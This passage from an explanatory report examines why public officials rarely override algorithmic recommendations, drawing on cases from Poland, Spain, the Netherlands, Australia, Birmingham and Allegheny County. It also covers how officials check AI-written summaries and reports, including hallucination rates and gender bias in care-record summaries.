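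Outsiders can also check ProPublica's work, because it published the records behind its figures. Three years after the article came out, Barenstein plotted the dates in those files and found the 998 extra reoffenders. DWP published only ratios, so if its analysts made a similar mistake, nobody outside the department could find it.

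## Why officials with doubts still approve the recommendation

Suppose the official in the invented case of the 58-year-old woman has found the outdated bank record and is fairly sure the software is wrong. Refusing her request still takes only one click. To approve it, the official has to type out reasons, wait for a supervisor to read them and hope the woman turns out to be honest.

### What an override costs

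Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that Spanish public employees risk more by departing from a software recommendation than by following it. An employee who departs from it has to justify this to superiors and takes the blame alone if something goes wrong. If the employee follows it and it proves wrong, the agency can attribute the harm to the protocol or to a statistical margin of error. *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will* similarly argues that rules on justification can make it "institutionally costly" to depart from a recommendation that nobody is formally obliged to follow.

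An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. An official measures every gain and loss in working hours. Writing reasons for an override takes 20 minutes. A correct override brings satisfaction worth one hour, while a mistaken one leads to explanations and worry equivalent to losing ten hours. The official loses nothing by agreeing, even if the recommendation is wrong. When the official is 90% sure that the recommendation is wrong, an override has an expected gain of 0.9 hours and an expected loss of 1.33 hours, so the official approves the recommendation. An override is worthwhile only when the official is at least about 94% sure.

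If the penalty for a mistaken override fell from ten hours to one, the official would need to be only 67% sure that the recommendation was wrong to override it. If the agency also stopped asking for written reasons, the official would override whenever the recommendation was more likely wrong than right. Under the original penalties, the official would still approve the recommendation even if training raised their certainty of an error from, say, 70% to 90%.

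Martínez Cristóbal's account is a legal argument rather than a measurement. It is also in tension with his claim that human oversight shifts all legal responsibility onto the employee who validates the output, because agreement would then not be safe either. Green similarly warns that oversight policies let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for harm. Whether agreement protects an official probably depends on what the employer does after a mistake.

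Whether agreeing is the safe choice also depends on what the system recommends. Kentucky's judges overrode most recommendations to release defendants without bail. Agreeing was not safe there, because a judge who follows such a recommendation can still face public anger if the defendant commits a crime. In a benefits office where the main worry is fraud, an official is more likely to get into trouble for wrongly approving a claim than for wrongly refusing one.

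### How Poland scored its unemployed

Officials in Poland's job centres could override a scoring system but rarely did, and their case is unusually well documented. The labour ministry kept the scoring rules secret until Panoptykon, a digital rights group, won access to them in court. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the rules in detail.

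The system used 24 questions. The software answered eight of them, such as age, sex and education, from existing records. A counsellor, the official responsible for the unemployed person, asked the other sixteen in an interview and chose each answer from a fixed list. Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people the ministry considered less employable. The software added up the points on two scales, one for how far the person was from finding a job and one for how ready they seemed to take one. It multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients, compared the results with cut-offs and recommended one of three profiles.

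The table shows what help people in each profile could apply for. The shares are early figures from Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*.

| Profile | Whom it was meant for | Available help | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The most employable | Job placement, and other services if the office could justify them | 2% |
| II | People who needed support | The full range, if there was money | 65% |
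| III | People furthest from work | Special or outsourced programmes, which few offices offered | 33% |

The unemployed could not appeal against their profile. The ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from them, because it feared people would tailor their answers.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. The three groups were not based on an analysis of what people needed or how likely they were to find work. The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling parliament or the public, and expected the change to affect hundreds of thousands of people. In practice, profile II held about 80% of the unemployed on average over the system's lifetime, as Flaszyńska (2020) reports in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*.

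A counsellor who thought someone in profile III could benefit from training might therefore have been right about the person even though the software was working as the ministry intended. The counsellor and the ministry would have disagreed about how to ration help.

### Why counsellors left the profiles alone

Counsellors could change any profile, but they had to type a justification into the system. A message highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded all changes. According to a ministry letter cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors had changed 0.58% of profiles by 2015. About half of the counsellors had never changed one. In almost a third of job centres, nobody changed any profiles in the first half-year.

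AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the system, puts the same early rate at just under 1 in 100. It reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The workload figures make the first reason plausible. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, or at most 15 seconds per required question. If a written justification took another five minutes, an override would have roughly doubled the time spent on the case. Counsellors this rushed may also have learned too little about the person to have any doubts.

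*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to override it. The paper's explanation includes differences between individual counsellors, but also circumstances such as an ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, local managers and working conditions. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected such circumstances. The Polish evidence supports this argument, although it doesn't show how many more profiles counsellors would have changed if, for example, the ministry had stopped recording overrides.

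The policy was ambiguous because the ministry left the final decision to counsellors but also wanted job centres across the country to apply the same criteria. In 2015 it reported that the algorithm had "significantly reduced" the variation between employees' decisions. Every override would have brought some of that variation back. In its handbook, the ministry did mention that counsellors could change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. That encouraged counsellors to look for people who were cheating the system, but not for people it had underestimated.

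Some counsellors did not want to change the result. People in profile III needed few appointments, sometimes only two a year, and one counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that this left more time for "these people who I can help". If more of their clients found work after a programme, job centres also received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. This gave them a reason to concentrate on people likely to succeed. A counsellor who left a struggling person in profile III could be acting on the software's result, the office's incentives and a personal opinion at the same time.

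Other counsellors influenced the profile before the software calculated it. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" when a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" when it was hygiene. Counsellors also had to decide what to enter when someone would accept a three-hour commute only for good pay. The system recorded none of these choices as overrides.

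This discretion did not always help the unemployed. Some counsellors put homeless people in profile III regardless of their score, which cut them off from most programmes. The override rate therefore understates counsellors' influence, but a higher rate would not necessarily have meant fairer treatment.

The system ended in June 2019. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled a year earlier that parliament, not the ministry, should have specified in law what personal data the system could use. Job centres had long been dissatisfied. Flaszyńska describes a 2016 ministry survey of 327 centres, in which 44.6% said profiling did not help them target support and 80.1% wanted the rules changed.

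### How to read an override rate

An override rate of 0.58% looks like proof that officials trusted the software too much, but it could also be right for software that is almost never wrong. What matters first is how the rate compares with the tool's error rate. If officials override a share o of recommendations and a share e are wrong, then

share of errors caught ≤ o ÷ e.

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and officials override 1%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. When the override rate is higher than the error rate, the limit is 100%. The table shows the limit for 10 overrides per 1,000 recommendations.

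| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Overrides per 1,000 | Most errors that officials could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | All 5, but at least 5 overrides were mistaken |
| 10 | 10 | All 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 (20%) |
| 200 | 10 | 10 (5%) |

Officials reach the limit only if every override corrects an error. If the only choice is to pay or refuse, and five of the ten overrides in the third row are right, officials correct five errors and introduce five new ones, so 50 decisions are still wrong. If only three overrides are right, the number of wrong decisions rises to 54.

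Even when the limit is low, an agency cannot tell from it why officials missed the errors. The agency can learn more by asking officials what they do when they disagree with a recommendation.

*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of one randomly chosen employee at each of 190 Polish job centres. When a profile seemed wrong, 9% never corrected it and 24% mostly did not, so about a third usually approved a recommendation they doubted. Another 9% corrected about half of such profiles, 40% corrected most and 18% corrected all of them.

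These answers suggest more willingness to override than the early figures do. Overrides seem to have become more common over time, though Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur still put them below 4% of cases. If "mostly" means three times out of four and "mostly not" means one in four, the average employee corrected about 58% of the profiles that seemed wrong. The total could then stay below 4% only if profiles seemed wrong in no more than about 7% of cases. That is possible, since staff who disliked the rules might have had few objections to individual profiles, or might have adjusted the answers before profiling. Employees may also have overstated how often they overrode the computer.

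The Polish system's error rate is difficult to estimate because no later event would show which profile was right. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues concluded that the ministry had used unreliable data and misapplied its statistical model, and Poland's state auditor found that people misunderstood some of the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile. If even 5% of the early profiles were wrong, officials corrected at most 12% of the errors, because they overrode 0.58% of the profiles.

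### High agreement in two Spanish systems

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer enters her answers to a series of questions, and the resulting risk level helps determine whether she gets police patrols or a place in a shelter. A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), found that officers accepted the score about 95% of the time, although they are trained to overrule it when the evidence warrants doing so. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit of the system, gives the same figure.

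According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), about 8% of women whom VioGén scored as negligible risk and 14% of those it scored as low risk reported further harm. A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women killed as negligible or low risk.

Out of 100 women with a low score, then, about 14 report further harm. If officers raised the score for five of the 100, they could give more protection to at most five of those 14. If they chose the five at random, they would pick fewer than one of the 14 on average. The outcomes show that many women with low scores were in danger, but officers could have acted on this only if something in the accounts of those 14 set them apart from the other 86.

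The killings do not show that the score was useless, either. About 85% of the women in active cases in November 2024 had scores indicating little risk. If that share was similar when the 98 women died, a woman with a higher score was roughly four times as likely to be killed as one with a low score. More than half of the victims had low scores partly because most women in active cases did.

It is still unclear why officers agree with the tool so often. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the criminologist Juan Jose Medina says "we don't have good answers" about how police use it. Officers might defer to the tool, find its rating reasonable or have no extra patrols to offer. In January 2025 the government announced a new version that requires more information about each victim and can no longer rate anyone as facing no risk. Removing the "no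 risk" rating, the most dangerous one an officer could accept, gives officers no new reason to disagree with a low score.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and informs decisions about leave and parole. Staff such as psychologists and social workers assess each prisoner on a list of risk factors, and about 100 "validators" decide whether the resulting risk level fits. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a justice department official says validators agree with the result "in 95% of cases, if not more". Some agreement is expected because the result depends on what the validators' colleagues enter.

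In 2014 data, RisCanvi gave a medium or high rating to 77% of prisoners who later reoffended and 43% of those who did not. Only 18% of prisoners with these ratings reoffended. These figures imply that about 11% of all prisoners reoffended. Of 1,000 prisoners, 84 would have had a medium or high rating and reoffended, 383 would have had such a rating and not reoffended, and 25 would have reoffended despite a low rating. If all 408 mismatches between rating and outcome counted as errors, validators who changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings could have corrected at most 12% of the errors.

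Validators who usually agree with the tool may be making a sensible choice. A medium rating is not wrong just because the prisoner does not reoffend, and nobody could have known in advance how each of the 408 would behave. The prison service has also updated the tool since 2014. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied it, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) tested a machine-learning version and found that people predicted reoffending more accurately with the algorithm's support than without it.

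### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Official inquiries can reveal more than an override rate, because they collect internal documents and question the people who wrote them. The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a childcare allowance, used a model trained on earlier claims to give new ones a risk score. Staff manually checked the claims with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

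Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the claims received no information about why a claim had scored highly. An official could have worked through a stack of claims from foreign nationals without knowing that nationality had helped to select them. The officials lacked this knowledge because of the way the tax authority had designed the review.

The selection of claims was only part of what went wrong. The tax authority also picked out parents in other ways, for example by investigating everyone who used a particular childminding agency. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs had to repay the whole allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. An official who checked a flagged claim carefully and correctly found a missing document could therefore still ruin a family. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court,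 upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so the courts did not support officials who thought it unjust.

The best-known internal objection came from Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority. In a March 2017 memo about the parents at one childminding agency, she concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. Palmen had legal expertise and put a clear conclusion in writing, so neither a lack of skill nor too much trust in software explains why her objection failed.

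Some evidence suggests that officials held misplaced beliefs, but more about the parents than about the software. A government advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner examined the same group of parents in 2019 and found "institutional bias" in how the authority had treated them. Officials who already suspected a family would have had little reason to question a high risk score.

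In December 2020, a parliamentary committee that had questioned officials and ministers published its report, Unprecedented Injustice. It criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. The inquiries showed that caseworkers applied a rule that everyone above them had approved or tolerated, but revealed less about what individual caseworkers thought. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's survey suggested that the scandal may have made Dutch civil servants warier of algorithms.

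### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt, which did not use machine learning. The department compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight. If the figures did not match and the recipient did not provide payslips or similar evidence, the department divided the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

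Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly declares no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her earnings across the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming benefits. The department would demand money back, but the law based her benefit on what she had earned in each fortnight, which an average could not prove.

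Before Robodebt, officials investigated such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for records. The scheme left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old, and from 2016 an online system handled most of the process. The department went from about 20,000 cases a year to about 20,000 a week. No official checked the calculation for many of the debts, so no one was in a position to override it.

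The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the legal objection predated the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2018, an outside law firm also advised the department that the practice was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft.

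Staff who dealt with the debts had not seen this advice, but some recognised the problem from their cases. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services in 2017 to warn that the scheme was treating recipients unfairly and ignoring information the department already held. Taylor understood the error but had no power to change the rule, and the department kept the scheme.

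Ignorance therefore explains some of what happened, mainly among staff who did not know the law. There is less sign that staff trusted the technology too much. The calculation was a division by 26, and anyone who had worked irregular hours could see the flaw in it. The scheme continued mainly because the department expected staff to apply its policy, and the people who could have changed that policy did not act on the objections.

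Even officials with the power to overturn a decision had little effect on the rule. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The tribunal did not publish his decisions. The department did not appeal against them and kept using the method for everyone else. It stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that doing so was unlawful. Government lawyers had first objected almost five years earlier. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

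## How officials check text written by AI

Anyone with old payslips could find the error in Robodebt's calculation by redoing it, but an official who receives an AI-written summary of a forty-page care assessment can't check it that way. Public employees now use generative AI to summarise records, draft reports and look up facts, often without telling anyone. One person whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed estimated that well over a thousand council users accessed ChatGPT each month.

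### What changes when the output is text

Text is easier to review than a risk score in one respect, because an official can check most statements in a summary against the source. Nobody can look up whether a score of 0.80 is right for one claimant.

An AI tool can get a summary wrong by inventing a fact, such as a hospital stay that never happened. It can also leave something out, or change the meaning, so that "needs help washing on bad days" becomes "occasionally needs help". An official who doubts the hospital stay can look it up, but has to read the source to find an omission, because nothing in the summary points to it.

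The quality of the writing gives officials little warning of errors, because an AI model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. By contrast, when a colleague hasn't read a file properly, the summary may be vague or clumsy in places.

Reading the source is also the work the tool was supposed to save. If a file takes an hour to read and its summary takes five minutes, an official who reads both spends five minutes more than one who reads only the file. A spot check is quicker but can easily miss an error. If one of the summary's 30 statements is false and the official looks up five at random, they have a one in six chance of finding it. An official can do better by starting with the statements that matter most to the decision, and identifying those takes knowledge of the rules rather than of AI.

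Override rates are not much use for text written by AI, because an official who rewrites one sentence of a draft and then signs it has neither accepted nor rejected the AI's output.

### A summary that its reader caught

One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a social worker who used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different". The social worker noticed because she read it, and the interviewee thought that if she hadn't, "the right care plan might not have been provided".

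The story is second-hand, and the interviewee did not say what the error was. The social worker presumably knew the case well enough to notice that the summary gave a completely different account. A slightly wrong summary would have been harder to catch. A colleague who took over the case and had only the summary would also have found this error harder to catch.

There is better evidence that people catch errors when they have the source in front of them. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study could check against the company tables, and they caught most of the misspelt or invented figures. But they had only one figure to compare with each table. Having the source is also not always enough, as participants missed most of the errors that required knowing the reporting rules.

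### A match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv without visiting fans. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, had decided on 16 October to keep them out, mainly because of what West Midlands Police had told it. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report. In it, they stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham, but no such match took place.

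In December the chief constable told MPs that the reference came from "social media scraping". In January he said that it came from a Google search and that his force did not use AI. A few days later he wrote to correct himself, saying that the source was Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) says that this use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not know about it at first.

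The invented match was one of several errors. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) listed eight inaccuracies in the police report. Cooke was then the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, who inspects police forces in England and Wales. Most of the errors concern disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

| What the police report stated | What Cooke's inspectors found |
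|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match; an interviewee traced it to a Copilot search |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently pro-Palestinian protesters |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

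Cooke linked only the West Ham match to Copilot. The committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query, but it did not say which. People were responsible for at least some of the rest, as the chief constable admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption".

The police could have checked these claims without any understanding of AI. They could have found the error about the West Ham match in a minute by looking at a list of fixtures, and corrected the claim about the river from the official Dutch reports, which they had already reviewed. The force also had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report had not passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

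Cooke and the committee both concluded that confirmation bias had affected how the police assessed Maccabi's fans. That fits the claims about Amsterdam, which made the fans look more dangerous than they had been. It fits the West Ham match less well, because a past fixture does not by itself make anyone look dangerous. The police may have found it too ordinary to check.

The Safety Advisory Group did not catch the errors either. The Home Affairs Committee thought the group's members should have questioned the police more, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Cooke was more sympathetic, thinking the force had made its case so emphatically that the group had little choice. The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Members who receive a police report after such a request will tend to assume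 the police have checked it. The force's own leaders did not know that part of the report came from an AI tool, so the group's members could hardly have known either.

In late November, after the match had taken place, The Sunday Times reported that it had asked the Dutch police about claims in the report and that they did not recognise some of them.

The invented fixture first appeared in the report eight days after the original ban, so it did not cause the ban. Other AI-generated claims may have contributed. The committee found some in a letter that a police commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October. According to Cooke, officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but the commanders would have had them in mind.

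In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, announced that it was investigating a former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC (2026) had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

### References that nobody looked up

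Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to review its system for penalising job seekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found in the report. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media.

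DEWR later released the journalist's email with other correspondence. The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford confirmed that two books the report attributed to her did not exist, and a 2012 journal article attributed to another scholar also seemed not to exist. The report gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney, the tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt. Its summary of Amato, the Federal Court case about Robodebt, contained errors, and according to Fortune the report quoted words that the court never wrote.

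Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case, and accepted that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department had approved AI for a different task, analysing computer code. The department complained that after the errors came to light, Deloitte still did not disclose its use of AI and blamed poor transcription. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Like the Safety Advisory Group, the officials who received the report had no particular reason to suspect invented references.

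An official could have searched a library catalogue and found within minutes that the two books did not exist. The Carney article was harder to check because it is real. According to the journalist's email, the report cited it to support principles for designing software, but the article criticises excessive conditions on welfare. An official who looked up the article might have corrected the title and moved on, but would have had to read it to see that it did not support the report's point.

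The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the report in September and said that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but if a finding stays the same when its source turns out not to exist, it was not based on that source. On its web page for the new version, DEWR (2025), the department mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but not the use of AI or the change to the summary of a court case.

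Outsiders could find the errors in Birmingham and Canberra because they could read the reports. Someone had leaked the police report, and the department had published Deloitte's report on its website. A summary in a care record has far fewer readers, and the person it describes may never see it. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often officials check AI-written text.

### How often models guess

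Some AI models are much more likely than others to make something up when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and business, as its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains. The questions have no multiple-choice options, and a model may decline to answer. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate:

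hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort (the effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

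Astra's 59% rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much difference the omission makes. At maximum effort, it answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. The table compares it with an invented model that knows less but rarely guesses.

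| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Partial or not attempted | 9 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% (12 of 21) | 4% (2 of 50) |

Astra answered fewer questions correctly than Fable, so it must have been wrong on at least 12% of all the questions.

Which model suits an agency depends on whether its officials check the answers. If they check nothing, the cautious model gives them two wrong answers per 100 questions instead of twelve. They can also see the limits of its knowledge from the questions it did not answer. If they check every answer, they may get more use from the model with more knowledge. A low rate does not mean that a model has much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8%.

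The test measures what models can recall, but a model that summarises a care assessment is given the document, so the rates can't predict how many errors a summary will contain. Artificial Analysis runs another test that is closer to office work. AI agents carry out legal tasks, and graders compare their work with the source documents. Work that contains a significant fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

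Officials may have little choice of model. When Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) came out in October, Google was offering its Gemini 4 models only to selected users. An official who opens an assistant such as Copilot may not know which model it uses.

### Summaries that treat people differently

A summary can be biased even if every sentence in it is accurate. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with the care records of 617 older people from a London council. Rickman made a male and a female version of each record, differing only in gender, and had several AI models summarise both.

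Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often than men's. It might describe a man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but a woman with the same record as managing well despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences by gender. Both models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently. Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care, but councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that understates a woman's needs could lead to her receiving less care.

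A social worker who checked the woman's summary against her file could find support for every statement in it. The social worker could see the bias only by comparing the summary with the one the same model would have written about a man. Rickman compared thousands of these pairs. A social worker could change the gender in the record and run the tool again, but a single pair would prove little because models often word the same summary differently from one run to the next.

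One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said parents had a related worry about support plans for children with special educational needs. They feared that "all the plans will start looking the same". An official who reads one plan at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. But the same interviewee saw an advantage in AI, because people can monitor a tool for bias but "you can't see the bias in a human's head". A council could run Rickman's test on its own records before giving staff a summarising tool, but it could not have tested the social workers who used to write the summaries in this way.

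## What helps officials catch errors

Officials do sometimes correct a faulty system. For about a year and a half after Allegheny County introduced its child-welfare screening tool in August 2016, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Screeners often made the decision that the correct score would have supported, even though they had never seen that score.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

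The fault was mainly in the database queries that supplied the tool with data. Some returned a zero for a person who had a record, so the tool scored the family without part of its history. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores screeners saw in 11,802 reports with the recalculated scores they should have seen.

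Screeners handled errors best when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but to only about 30% of the rest. They investigated families whose correct score was in the highest-risk group about equally often whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

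They did less well with scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", which meant a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that they investigated overrated families less often than correctly rated ones with the same displayed score. They may have worried less about making an unnecessary visit than about leaving a child in danger.

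These results do not show that anyone noticed a wrong score. The correct score came from records that screeners could also read, so a screener who read them and ignored the tool would have tended to agree with the correct score. But screeners did not ignore the tool altogether. They investigated 58% of the families in the true highest-risk group before the county introduced it and 71% afterwards.

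The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners' judgement was sound. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that investigators do not see the score, so they were not just agreeing with it.

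Catching a wrong score in one case is also different from discovering that the software is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the tool's inputs. But they add that screeners might just as well have trusted those inputs and stopped reading the original records.

### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that Allegheny's staff also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. The study compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using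 the tool, the gap was 9 points.

The county then told the researchers that some of their data was unsuitable and sent them a better dataset. They published the new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Corrected data | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
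|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main finding held in the second analysis, but another was reversed. The tool alone was more accurate than staff in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the second (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is better.

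Interviews suggested some reasons why staff disagreed with the tool. Many thought it gave scores that were too high to families who had a lot of contact with public services, and in Allegheny these are more often Black families. One caseworker wanted to close a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so a home investigation would have achieved nothing. Several staff stressed that they did not base decisions on race, though some considered that people might report Black families too readily.

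A smaller gap does not by itself prove that staff corrected errors. If they had followed the tool in half of the cases and decided the rest by coin toss, the gap would still have fallen from 17.9 points to about 9. The evidence from the faulty scores makes it unlikely that staff disagreed with the tool at random, but comparing the gaps cannot rule this out. The comparison also cannot show how large the gap should be, since some of it may reflect real differences in children's need for protection.

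Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared staff decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. They found that reports involving Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children, and that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was concentrated among high-risk reports, for which an investigation is the default.

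Both findings can be true, since staff using the tool could have a smaller gap than either staff or the tool alone. How much the tool narrowed the gap is less certain. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the gap barely changed after the tool was introduced. However, they counted children over a shorter period, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports over almost ten years. Rittenhouse and colleagues also have to assume that nothing else changed the gap at the same time. One of them, Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool.

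### What the screeners had

Allegheny's screeners had several advantages over an official who sees only a name and a flag. They could open the family's records and knew what the caller had reported. They could disagree with the score, although in the most serious cases this needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues observed that caseworkers made a recommendation before they ran the tool, and that they often discussed difficult cases with coworkers at nearby desks.

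Many screeners also had experience deciding cases without a score. This advantage may fade as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced hotline workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without it. Newer staff are not necessarily wrong to do so, but they may have had less practice reading the records themselves.

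A randomised trial in another American county suggests that similar working conditions can make a tool useful. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether child-protection teams could see a risk score for a reported family, with a sample of 4,681. The teams had about five members, could read the family's history and were free to ignore the score. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although those teams did not investigate more families overall.

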